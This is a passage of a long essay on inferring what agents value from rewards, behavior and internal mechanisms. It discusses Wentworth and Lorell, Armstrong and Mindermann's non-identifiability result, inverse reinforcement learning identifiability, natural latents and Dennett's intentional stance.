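The comparison also gives a test for whether values have changed. When a viewer notices a scratch on an object in a video, they can look back at earlier frames to check whether it is new or was there all along. Similarly, a person's values have changed if two sets of values, one earlier and one later, compress the rewards better than any single set does. Otherwise, only the person's beliefs about their values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell count aging and pregnancy as real changes in values, and the discovery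 of squeamishness about power as a change in beliefs. A drug rush is neither, and is more like half the television screen turning blue, which viewers attribute to a broken television.

To illustrate the criterion, suppose a rat tastes salt 200 times. Of the first 100 signals, 90 are bad, and of the last 100, 90 are good. A single fixed value for salt predicts each signal no better than a coin flip, so recording all of them takes 200 bits. With a separate value for each half, each signal takes an average of 0.47 bits. All 200 then take 94 bits, plus about 8 to record when the switch happened and a few to state the second value, so two sets of values are clearly better than one.

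But salt-starved rats, an example a commenter took from the researcher Steven Byrnes, seem not to change their values at all. They dislike salt until their bodies run short of it, and then they like it. The commenter preferred to say that they value a stable balance throughout. The reply was that the criterion supports this description if a constant value for balance compresses the rewards better than changing values would. It probably does. If the 200 signals switch direction ten times, recording when they switch takes about 54 bits. The rule "salt is good when the body lacks it" needs no such list, as long as the brain also tracks how much salt the body has.

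Whether an agent has one set of values or two therefore depends on which conditional rules are short. "Children matter more once you have them" is about as short as the rule for salt, so by the same reasoning parenthood might not change anyone's values. Which rules are short depends on the concepts available for stating them.

### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes accepts much of this picture but disagrees about drugs. Some drug users say the drug is hijacking their reward system, while others say they love it. He thinks the difference is whether they find the idea of themselves pursuing the drug attractive. Someone who finds that idea unattractive, perhaps for social reasons, will describe the craving as an intrusion. The label "unreliable reward" would then result from what the person finds motivating, not from a neutral judgment about evidence. Wentworth and Lorell's side replied that the two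 accounts are compatible. A person's model of the world includes a model of the self, so the drug and "me taking the drug" can produce different rewards and get different values.

Commenting on *What Is the Alignment Problem*, Byrnes objected that the proposal defines desires rather than values. People desire to scratch an itchy nose, but few would list nose-scratching among their values. A man who stays in bed past his alarm desires the soft pillow, but if asked, he would probably say that lying there doesn't accord with his values. Byrnes reserves "values" for things that attract people both directly and when they imagine themselves pursuing them. He wouldn't mind if an AI stopped his nose from itching, but he would mind if it removed a wish for children to "solve" the problem of not having any.

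Wentworth replied that scratching an itch is a value, though a minor one. He agreed that self-reflection is central, and explained it as a check on the evidence. If doing something is rewarding but thinking of oneself doing it isn't, the brain has reason to suspect that the reward doesn't come from its real values. This fits Byrnes's cases into the model reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the brain should trust the reflective signal over the direct one. Social pressure can distort the reflective signal, just as a drug distorts the direct one.

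Byrnes's other question led Wentworth to change his mind about what drives decisions. Something in the brain must drive them directly, in the sense that people do whatever it scores highly. Wentworth had assumed that this was a person's estimate of their values, but people sometimes do things that they know at the time are against their values. He concluded that neither values nor estimates of values can play this role. Byrnes thinks the driver is a learned function outside the brain's model of the world. The model may include a representation of this function, but he says the representation is distinct from the function, just as a mental image of an arm is distinct from the arm.

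To test whether reward is the only basis of values, one commenter imagined a person whose reward signals all vanish and who receives a device for programming new ones. The commenter expected the person to restore something like the old rewards, which suggests that values can exist without reward. In reply, Wentworth and Lorell's side compared the brain to a messaging app that keeps its messages in a database and a temporary copy elsewhere. If the database fails, engineers can rebuild it from the copy, but in normal operation the database is the authoritative version. This analogy defends reward as the basis of values in ordinary cases. But the person in the thought experiment would be relying on stored estimates, with no new evidence to correct them.

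### A version from reinforcement learning

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, reaches a similar view from a puzzle about reinforcement learning. The theory gives reward two jobs, teaching the system and being what the system tries to maximize. In a common learning rule, V(s) is the system's estimate of how much reward will follow situation s. After a step from s to s′ that brings reward r, the system computes

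δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and adds δ to V(s). If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1, with both estimates starting at 0, δ is 1 and the sound comes to predict cheese.

In animals, simple innate signals triggered by food or injury seem suitable for teaching but not as targets. If the signals were the targets, science and love would only be ways of getting more of them. Sophisticated goals, such as one's children flourishing, are better targets. But people acquire these goals, and if they acquire them by learning, that learning needs its own target.

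De Font-Reaulx separates the agent's target from its reward signals. The target is a hidden quantity, *basic value*, and the signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. In his model, an unknown parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. The agent keeps a probability for each possible θ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each signal. Simple learning rules can also be used, with the signal in place of the reward r. Their estimates converge on the truth if, along with some standard assumptions, the signal is right on average about the basic value of each step. They don't converge on the truth if the signal is systematically misleading, as when θ assigns higher basic value to healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar.

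The two accounts disagree about the sugar example. For Wentworth and Lorell, values are whatever best summarizes the rewards. If a man's rewards track sugar all his life and nothing in them suggests a fault, he values sugar. For de Font-Reaulx, the same man might value healthy eating and never find out. That requires something other than the signals to determine θ, and de Font-Reaulx leaves it open whether anything in the world makes estimates of basic value accurate. He says only that basic value is a quantity that regulates motivation, and that we could explain a man's pursuit of holiness even if nothing were holy. The accounts also differ on whether values change. In de Font-Reaulx's, basic value never changes, and only the estimates of it do.

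### People who act against what they value

Wentworth and Lorell don't claim that values inferred from reward are natural latents, but their theorems suggest when such values would be. Values are redundant over two batches of a person's rewards if each batch involves enough of what the person cares about. They mediate between the batches if nothing else lasting, such as a drug habit, affects both. An observer who sees only behavior doesn't see these rewards, so the theorems don't guarantee that the observer will find the same latent.

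The example of the man who stays in bed shows how the two latents can differ. In a hypothetical population, half of all people value early rising and half value sleeping in. Independently, half act on their values in the morning, and half stay in bed whatever they value. An observer watches enough mornings in each batch to learn what each person usually does. A quarter of the people usually get up, and they must value early rising. The other three quarters usually stay in bed, and a third of them value early rising. On average, 0.69 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about a person's values remains, however long the observer watches.

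So the value isn't redundant over mornings. It doesn't mediate between them either, because people who value early rising differ persistently in whether they get up early. The natural latent is whether the person usually gets up early. An observer who called this latent the goal would conclude that the man wants to lie in.

Observing other contexts could reveal more about a person's values. Suppose each batch also includes five evenings when the person chooses whether to set an early alarm, and the choice matches their values nine times out of ten. The value is then redundant, with an error no larger than in the two-goal example. An observer who makes the same predictions and explains everything the batches share can work out the value, but also needs a variable for whether people stay in bed. The calculation doesn't show that setting the alarm expresses a value while staying in bed is only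 a temptation. An observer could equally describe the person as truly valuing sleep and having an anxious habit of setting alarms.

An observer with access to the rewards could settle this. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth suggests that the "yumminess" people feel when they imagine something measures how much they value it. A commenter, paul dfr, replied that having a room to sleep in is among the things he cares about most, yet he feels little when he thinks about it, and that keeping an important commitment can feel bad. Feelings are therefore an unreliable substitute for measuring reward. De Font-Reaulx observes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023) that people care about much more than their actions can show, so behavior is also a limited substitute.

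### Goals that shape the model

In the pointers problem and both accounts of reward, the agent's variables are taken as given, and the question is which of them it values. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that goals help create the variables. They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. To a thirsty person, various objects are all cups because one can drink from them, even if they have no deeper similarity.

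In their example, six routes lead from someone's home to a park. If the person only wants to reach the park, all six are equivalent. If the person also wants coffee, the routes fall into two groups, those that pass a favorite café and those that don't.

Formally, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. In a given environment, each policy makes some experiences more probable than others, and a goal g ranks these probability distributions. Two distributions are equivalent if the agent ranks each at least as high as the other. The agent's *telic states* (from the Greek for "end") are the resulting classes:

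S_g = Δ(H) / ~g

Here Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over experiences, and ~g means "equivalent for goal g". A hungry rat that cares only about reaching food puts two policies in the same class if they are equally likely to get it there, but it groups policies differently when it is thirsty.

Exact ties are rare, so Amir and colleagues also allow a tolerance. They don't discuss the resulting difficulty that policies no longer fall into separate classes. With a tolerance of 0.05, a policy that reaches food with probability 0.54 is equivalent to one with probability 0.50 and to one with probability 0.58, but those two aren't equivalent to each other.

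Amir and colleagues say that agents construct telic states rather than discover them. If that were true of all an agent's variables, agents with different goals would have no particular reason to share any of them. It would also be pointless to fix an agent's ontology first and then look for its goal, because the goal would already have determined the ontology.

*What Is the Alignment Problem* gives reasons to think that goals mostly depend on the variables in the agent's model, rather than the reverse. A farmer may want his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. That goal makes sense only if hens peck one another in a consistent order, which is a fact about hens. Amir and colleagues also rely on such facts. They assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment and set aside how it acquired one. The walker can't group the routes without knowing where the café is. So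 goals seem to select variables rather than create them.

Even selection weakens the guarantee that natural latents provide. The theorem about mediators applies only to an agent that explains everything two parts of the world share. A walker who doesn't care about coffee may never notice the café, and so may have no explanation for why the smell of coffee and a line of people on the sidewalk occur together. His model then need not contain the café, even though the café is a natural latent. A definition that fixes an agent's ontology before its goal would have to specify which parts of the world the agent explains, and that may depend on the goal.

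Aronowitz claims in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way a person divides up possibilities can be part of what that person values. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch. She might eat something else if she asked "spicy or not?" instead. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life.

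The obvious alternative is that such divisions merely reflect values located elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for a robot that an engineer builds to work in hedge mazes. The engineer can score each simplified representation c by

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the robot can make with c, and C(c) is the cost of computing with it. A robot that trims the hedges needs to represent their height, while one that only has to get out can use a floor plan. The reward determines the best representation, so the representation adds nothing to the robot's values.

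She argues that people's divisions have other sources. In one experiment, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there. This is good evidence that people's divisions don't derive entirely from their current values, but weaker evidence that the divisions are themselves values, since French speakers presumably don't care more about changes of direction. Aronowitz knows of no study that tests whether past values persist in people's divisions as they do in Masha's.

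Aronowitz's other main example is Hamza, who always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes, although he knows that a visible coating matters more to birds. Aronowitz would call someone who regularly did this ambivalent about birds, while the more usual description is that he cares about them but plans badly. Reminding him about coatings just before he orders might show which description fits. If he changes the order at once, his way of dividing the options looks like a habit. If he resists, ambivalence is more plausible.

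If Aronowitz is right, an observer can't first establish which variables an agent uses and then look for its values only in how it ranks outcomes. An observer who holds Masha's habits of thought fixed along with her skill, as in the conditional definition of a goal, would remove some of her values before looking for them. If the observer doesn't hold those habits fixed, the latent will contain both her old divisions and her new preferences, and the observer will still have to decide which of them count as goals. Aronowitz limits her argument to agents that have to simplify to decide. In at least one standard theory of ideal choice, how an agent divides up the possibilities never affects how desirable an act is, so this problem may matter less for agents that can consider more possibilities.

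## How far behavior can settle what a system wants

Most of the methods described so far assume a rule for how a system turns its goal into acts. Baker and colleagues assumed that their alien takes roughly efficient routes, and MEG relies on a similar rule. Without such a rule, the same behavior can fit opposite goals. The man who stays in bed past his alarm may like rising late, or he may value rising early and fail to do it. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the rule has to infer both from the same behavior.

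### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

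p(R) = π

In the theorem, the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, so watching the agent for longer can't help. Even with that knowledge, every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

A more troubling pair comes from reversing both parts. Let −p be the planner that does for any reward function what p would do for its negative. Then

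(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose a woman always picks tea over coffee. She may score tea 1 and coffee 0 and pick the higher score, or score tea −1 and coffee 0 and pick the lower. Noisy choices are ambiguous in the same way. A system that picks A over B nine times in ten may score A one point above B with a β of 2.2, or one point below B with a β of −2.2.

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two milder kinds of ambiguity. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling them all, never changes what an agent prefers, so this ambiguity is harmless. Two goals may also lead to the same acts in the contexts an observer has seen, but observing the agent in other contexts can tell them apart. The reversed pair makes the same predictions as the original in every context.

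The difference matters because a helper who gets the sign wrong will work against the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about *regret*, which is how far a helper falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function that the agent's behavior can't rule out and under which the helper's regret is at least half the largest possible.

Preferring simple explanations normally helps choose between hypotheses, but it doesn't settle which pair is right here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding the instruction "apply p to R" to that program gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as an agent that wants nothing and follows π out of habit, or one that wants only to do exactly what π prescribes.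 These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Negating both parts of a pair also takes only a few instructions, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

Those results hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the descriptions people find sensible are longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description has to specify the size of each bias like this, and people don't always agree on what counts as a bias.

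Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as rational. Observation can't supply these. People must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's motives.

### What a known planner settles

Behavior settles much more if the observer knows the planner. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that maximize present and future reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, which leads to the noise rule from inverse planning. The observer knows the size of the bonus (λ), how much each step of delay discounts a reward (γ), and the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. But one policy still isn't enough. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. The reward function

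f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

then produces exactly the policy π. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The policy supplies only 80 independent ones, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so 20 remain free.

In an invented example, a system chooses between two rooms with equal probability at every step. It values a reward one step away half as much as a reward now (γ = 0.5). The system may not care which room it is in, or it may gain one unit for each step it begins in the first room and lose half a unit for each step it ends there. In the second case, the loss from ending a step in the first room exactly cancels the discounted gain from beginning the next step there, so the system still chooses at random.

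Changing the discount rate makes the two systems behave differently. If γ is 0.9 and λ is 1, the system with negative and positive rewards picks the first room about 60 percent of the time, while the indifferent one still picks at random. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function is enough to determine that function, up to an added constant, if their discount rates or the effects of their actions differ in a suitable way. Observing behavior in varied contexts therefore helps a great deal in identifying rewards when the planner is known.

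The planner also has to be right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no realistic model of how people's preferences lead to behavior will be completely accurate. They ask whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong goal or a badly wrong one. For the man in bed, the inferred goal would be badly wrong. Suppose an observer assumes that each of his acts fits his values nine times in ten, independently of the others. Ten mornings in bed then give odds of 9^10 to one, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favor of his valuing sleeping in over his valuing early rising. If he values early rising but can't resist a soft pillow, more mornings in bed will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

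The same difficulty affects biologists' judgments of bacteria. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) discusses recent work suggesting that *E. coli* is worse at following chemical gradients than it seems. Biologists take the cell's goal for granted and judge how well it pursues that goal. An observer who instead assumed that the cell plans perfectly would conclude that it also wants something else.

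### The search for a model inside *E. coli*

Wentworth ran into a similar problem when he tried to find a probabilistic model inside a real system. In the AXRP interview, he described how *E. coli* tracks sugar. When the cell senses sugar, it attaches phosphate groups to a molecule on its surface. The number of groups returns to a baseline if the sugar concentration holds steady, but stays high while the concentration rises. A biologist might call this number the cell's estimate of whether it is moving toward more sugar.

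Wentworth looked for the simplest kind of model, *naive Bayes*, in which one hidden cause produces several measurements that are independent given the cause. Someone who reasons with such a model adds up the evidence from each measurement. A system that turns inputs x1, x2 and so on into an output f therefore contains a naive Bayes model if, for some functions G, g1, g2 and so on and some constant c,

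G(f(x1, x2, …)) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + …

G decodes the output as the log odds of the hidden cause, and each g is the evidence from one input. Every system satisfies the equation if G gives the same value for every output, so the search needs further assumptions. If G has to vary with the output, the equation excludes some systems. For example, when f outputs whether two switches are in different positions, no such G can turn that output into a sum of one term per switch.

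Wentworth tried a very simplified version on equations that biologists had fitted to *E. coli* chemotaxis. The equations for the match were linear, which made the test practical, but he reports in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that it was "extremely numerically unstable". In an unstable problem, tiny changes in the data produce large changes in the answer. For instance, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1, but changing 2.001 to 2.002 makes the solution x = 0, y = 2. Wentworth traced the instability to the match, which was specified too loosely for the cell's equations to determine a single model. Cao and colleagues warn of a similar risk for their theorem, because estimates of a policy always contain errors.

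This failure led him to propose the two constraints described earlier: the variables in an agent's model must correspond to things in its surroundings, and only some structures count as things.

The theory of natural latents suggests another reason for the failure, though Wentworth doesn't give it. In a naive Bayes model, the hidden cause must mediate between the measurements but need not be redundant over them. Many different latents can mediate between the same measurements, as Bob's "coin plus weather" showed.

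### What the missing constraints rule out

Suppose the cell keeps swimming whenever its number of phosphate groups is high. In one description, a high number represents "heading uphill" and the cell wants to go up. In a second, it represents "heading downhill" and the cell wants to go down. In a third, it represents "heading uphill", but the cell wants to go down and always does the opposite of what would help.

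Wentworth's first constraint eliminates the second description, because the number is high when the cell is heading uphill. This is progress, since it prevents an observer from reversing a system's beliefs and goals together. But it doesn't eliminate the third description, in which the belief is accurate and the goal concerns the same gradient. His other constraint doesn't help, since it concerns whether the cell is a thing, not what it wants.

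Requiring the goal to be a natural latent rules out different descriptions. The table shows four of them for the two-goal system, in which half of all systems usually pick A and half usually pick B. Each batch again contains five choices, and errors are in bits.

| What a system that usually picks A wants | How it chooses | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Picks the better option nine times in ten | 0 | 0.043 |
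| B | Picks the worse option nine times in ten | 0 | 0.043 |
| To make its usual choice | Makes that choice nine times in ten | 0 | 0.043 |
| Nothing | Follows a habit nine times in ten | 0.92 | 0 |

Naturality eliminates only the last description. There the goal is the same for every system, so it explains none of the 0.92 bits that the batches share. The other three goals have identical errors because they are the same variable with different labels. For any one-to-one relabeling h,

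H(h(G)|X1) = H(G|X1) and I(X1;X2|h(G)) = I(X1;X2|G)

Natural latents over the same observables determine each other, but this leaves open what their values mean.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes such limits in terms of transformations between reward functions. A model of behavior determines a reward function *up to* a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second. By analogy, naturality determines a goal only up to relabeling. There are two ways to match labels to two possible goals, and more than 3.6 million ways to match them to ten. Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves only a constant undetermined, but it assumes a known planner.

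Requiring agents to adapt doesn't settle the labels either. In the earlier lever example, a system that wants B and reliably makes the worse choice will also change levers after the swap, because it keeps getting A.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth admits a closely related gap, which is that the theory reveals little about representations or laws. The meaning of a goal variable's values depends on a law that relates goals and beliefs to acts.

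We can use the gas law to help choose labels for temperature. Pressure times volume is proportional to temperature only on a scale that starts at absolute zero and runs upward, so reversing the numbers on a thermometer would complicate the law. A law of agency might similarly rule out randomly scrambled labels for ten goals. But it probably wouldn't determine the sign of a goal, since "pick the highest score" and "pick the lowest score" are equally simple rules.

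The obvious remedy is to assume that a system is better than chance at getting what it wants. This assumption is normative but mild. Evolution or training can explain why a system is good at pursuing something, but it would be a strange coincidence if either produced a system that wanted one thing and always achieved the opposite. The assumption rules out the second row of the table.

Ordinary irrationality is harder, because the observer has to decide how much better than chance the system is, and at what. Someone who assumes perfect competence will treat every slip and habit as something the system wanted, which leads to the third row. Wentworth's proposal to count only distant outcomes would help there, because it would exclude a desire to make one's usual choice, which concerns one's own acts. But it wouldn't distinguish mistakes about distant outcomes from unusual tastes.

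*Learning human preferences*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, suggests richer assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Treating a goal as a natural latent already includes part of that assumption, because a belief that changes between two batches can't be redundant over them.

A reader of that essay thought simplicity should play a larger role, and gave the example of two hockey teams that switch ends for the second period. If a description lists the net a team is attacking separately from the rest of its play, only that item has to change when the teams switch. This is a good reason to expect a separate goal variable, and that variable might well be a natural latent over several stretches of play within one period. But an observer could still interpret a team attacking the north net as wanting to score in the south net and repeatedly making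 mistakes.

### What capable agents reveal about their beliefs

An observer who knew what a system believes could learn more from its behavior about what it wants. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent contains an accurate model of its environment.

The agents in the theorem receive their goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully, and the agent can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probabilities of their effects never change. If P is the probability that an action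 in one state leads to another state, the policy then determines an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.25, for example, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 reveals it to within about 0.065.

The proof uses either-or goals as a series of bets. Suppose a mouse on ice slips on a quarter of its steps and is about to take 20 steps. An experimenter lets it choose as its goal either slipping at most r times or slipping more than r times. The best choice is whichever is more likely. When r is 4, "more than four" has a probability of 0.59. When r is 5, "at most five" has a probability of 0.62. A competent mouse will therefore switch from "more than r" to "at most r" when r rises from 4 to 5, which shows that its policy reflects a slipping rate of about a quarter.

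Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length an agent could handle with little average loss. This suggests the procedure may work for imperfect agents, though the environment was very small.

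A companion result shows that the theorem fails for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can act optimally without its policy revealing anything definite about the probabilities, so no procedure could recover them. Even capable agents don't have to learn about very unlikely events. The original theorem also requires full observation, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partial observation.

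The procedure recovers a model of how the environment works, but the agent might not consult any such model when it plans. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant for agents that may be mistaken about the world. If an agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model instead.

They place the theorem alongside two older kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model of the environment. Their procedure derives a model of the environment from a policy and a set of known goals. Each needs two of the three to find the third, so an observer who has only the policy can't derive the goal or the model with these methods.

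If a system takes instructions, an observer may be able to start separating what it believes from what it wants, although Richens and colleagues don't propose this. The system described earlier always chooses the left box, either because it wants A and thinks A is there or because it wants B and thinks B is there. An observer could ask it to fetch A, then B, and see where it looks for each. That would show where it believes they are, and its choice when nobody has asked for anything would then show which one it wants.

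This would be useful in practice, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system uses the same beliefs and skill when it acts for itself as when it acts on request. People, for example, often give better advice than they follow. The second is that the system is trying to follow the instructions. An instruction is something else the system observes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, and a system that fetches A on request might want to disobey and always fail. Bacteria and markets take no instructions, so an observer would need other evidence of their beliefs.

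### Looking inside the system

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes two senses in which a system can have a goal. A system is *behaviorally* goal-directed if assuming it has a goal helps predict what it does. It is *mechanistically* goal-directed if its internal machinery divides into a representation of a goal and a process that pursues it. A program that solves mazes may search through possible paths or follow good rules of thumb, and an observer who sees only a few solved mazes may not be able to tell which.

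A reader objected that the two programs wouldn't behave alike in every possible maze. That is probably true of most rules of thumb, which suggests that some of the missing evidence is behavior in unusual contexts. The essay conjectures that systems that pursue complicated goals in diverse environments will also have goal-directed internal mechanisms. Richens and colleagues' theorem supports a similar claim about knowledge of the world, but it doesn't show that a capable agent contains a separate goal or an explicit search.

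Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show what an observer could gain by looking inside an agent. Alice has a full house, and only one possible pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

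The two versions of Alice would run different programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, provided the variable named "chance of winning" did represent her chance of winning.

*Learning human preferences* explains why this proviso matters. Many mechanisms can produce the same behavior, and the parts of one mechanism can be labeled in many ways. If someone erased the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" from a diagram of a mind, another person could put them back the wrong way round without changing any connections. According to the essay, favoring simplicity is a good guide to the mechanism but a poor guide to the labels. In the simplest labeling, beliefs and preferences may only pass information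 to one large module that does everything else.

Wentworth's first constraint is more useful inside the system than outside it, because an observer can test internal variables against the world one at a time. Over many hands of poker, a variable that represents the chance of winning should be high before hands Alice wins and low before hands she loses. If it is, the label "chance of winning" is no longer arbitrary, and the observer can distinguish the Alice who calls when she expects to win from the one who calls when she expects to lose.

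Even this does not rule out the reversed planner. Someone could still insist that the first Alice wants to lose and has a mechanism that always picks the wrong action. But in a system that learns, plans and explains itself, the reversal would have to extend to every other process that uses the same scores, including the one that raised them after a win. A reversal that thorough changes no predictions about the system's behavior or internals, so an observer who only wants predictions can ignore it.

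Partial conflicts are more of a problem. In the man who stays in bed, one process may give the pillow a high score while another gives the thought of lying there a low one. Someone who could read both scores would know why he stays in bed, but would still need a normative assumption to decide which score represents what he wants.

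## Whether agency lies in the system or in the observer

If an observer has to assume something about rationality to find a system's goal, the goal may seem to come from the observer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of agency that allows for the observer's role without making agency a matter of opinion.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer works out the system's behavior from its makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the system will do what it was built to do. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in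 its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett holds that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. The strategy works on people, clams and chess programs, and to a limited extent on thermostats. It even works on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that he had protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

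One objection to locating agency in the system is that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would never need to mention beliefs, so perhaps people are believers only to observers with human limitations. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett replies that the Martians would miss patterns in human behavior that are objective but visible only from the intentional stance.

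jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, accepts Dennett's account and concludes that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. One reader replied that this is true of whether anything "is" anything. Another objected that limits on what people can know about the sky don't deprive it of a color.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the same essay, asked a more practical question. If being an agent just means that goals have predicted a system's behavior well so far, why should they keep predicting it well in unfamiliar circumstances? jbkjr answered that the definition could require the predictions to carry over, but agreed that explaining why they would carry over requires further assumptions about the system's internal workings.

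### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. His example is a grid of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "five black bars" is much shorter. If some dots are wrong, the description must also list the exceptions.

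He gives no totals, but they are easy to estimate. If 1 percent of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. If a quarter are wrong, it takes about 730 bits, and the pattern is still real. If half are wrong, it takes all 900, and there is no pattern left. By this standard, the bars would still be there if the same dots were written as a string of base-16 digits, though someone looking at the string would probably not notice them.

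Several patterns can be real at once, because more than one description of the data may be shorter than a full list of it. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their accounts mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about important matters. Each blames noise for his own failed predictions. If neither predicts better in the long run, Dennett says, no deeper fact settles which account describes Ella's real beliefs, and the choice is up to the observer.

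The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two ways of recording the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Jones and Brown disagree about particular cases.

### What natural latents would add

Natural latents over the same observables determine each other, which is the relation Davidson described, so naturality is a stricter standard than Dennett's.

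Suppose the bars can start at any of 20 positions, a quarter of the dots are wrong, and the observables are the top five rows and the bottom five. Either half reveals the starting position with less than a one in a thousand chance of error. Given that position, the errors in the two halves are independent, so the starting position is a natural latent. Any observer who predicts the dots correctly and explains everything the halves share can therefore work out the starting position, even one who sees only digits.

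Now suppose that two rows in the top half have the same errors. This repetition makes the picture easier to compress, so Dennett would count it as a real pattern. But it doesn't connect the top half to the bottom half, so an observer who wants to predict one half from the other can ignore it.

Naturality also settles part of an argument that Dennett leaves to taste. In an earlier example, Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, while Brown finds further order in those errors. Each claims that his own pattern is perfectly real. If the errors in the bottom half partly follow those in the top half, Brown's account determines where the bars start, which is all that Jones knows, but Jones's account doesn't determine Brown's. So Brown's account objectively contains Jones's, though whether the extra detail is worth the effort may be a matter of taste.

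The case of Ella is harder because the theorem requires the two observers to make the same predictions, and her interpreters don't. Suppose each interpreter is right nine times in ten on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. One interpreter's forecast leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each answer, while the two forecasts together leave 0.26, so anyone who used both accounts would predict Ella better than either man does. Dennett's indeterminacy depends partly on observers finding it too demanding to use both. But the combined forecast wouldn't show which account described her real beliefs.

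In a footnote, Dennett describes two people who do agree exactly on how a machine will behave, but interpret it as two different computers and disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Because they agree on the behavior, the theorem can apply. If one person's variable is natural over two stretches of that behavior, the other can compute it from his own variable, provided his own explains everything the two stretches share. They can still disagree about the errors, just as two observers can agree on a goal variable but disagree about what its values mean.

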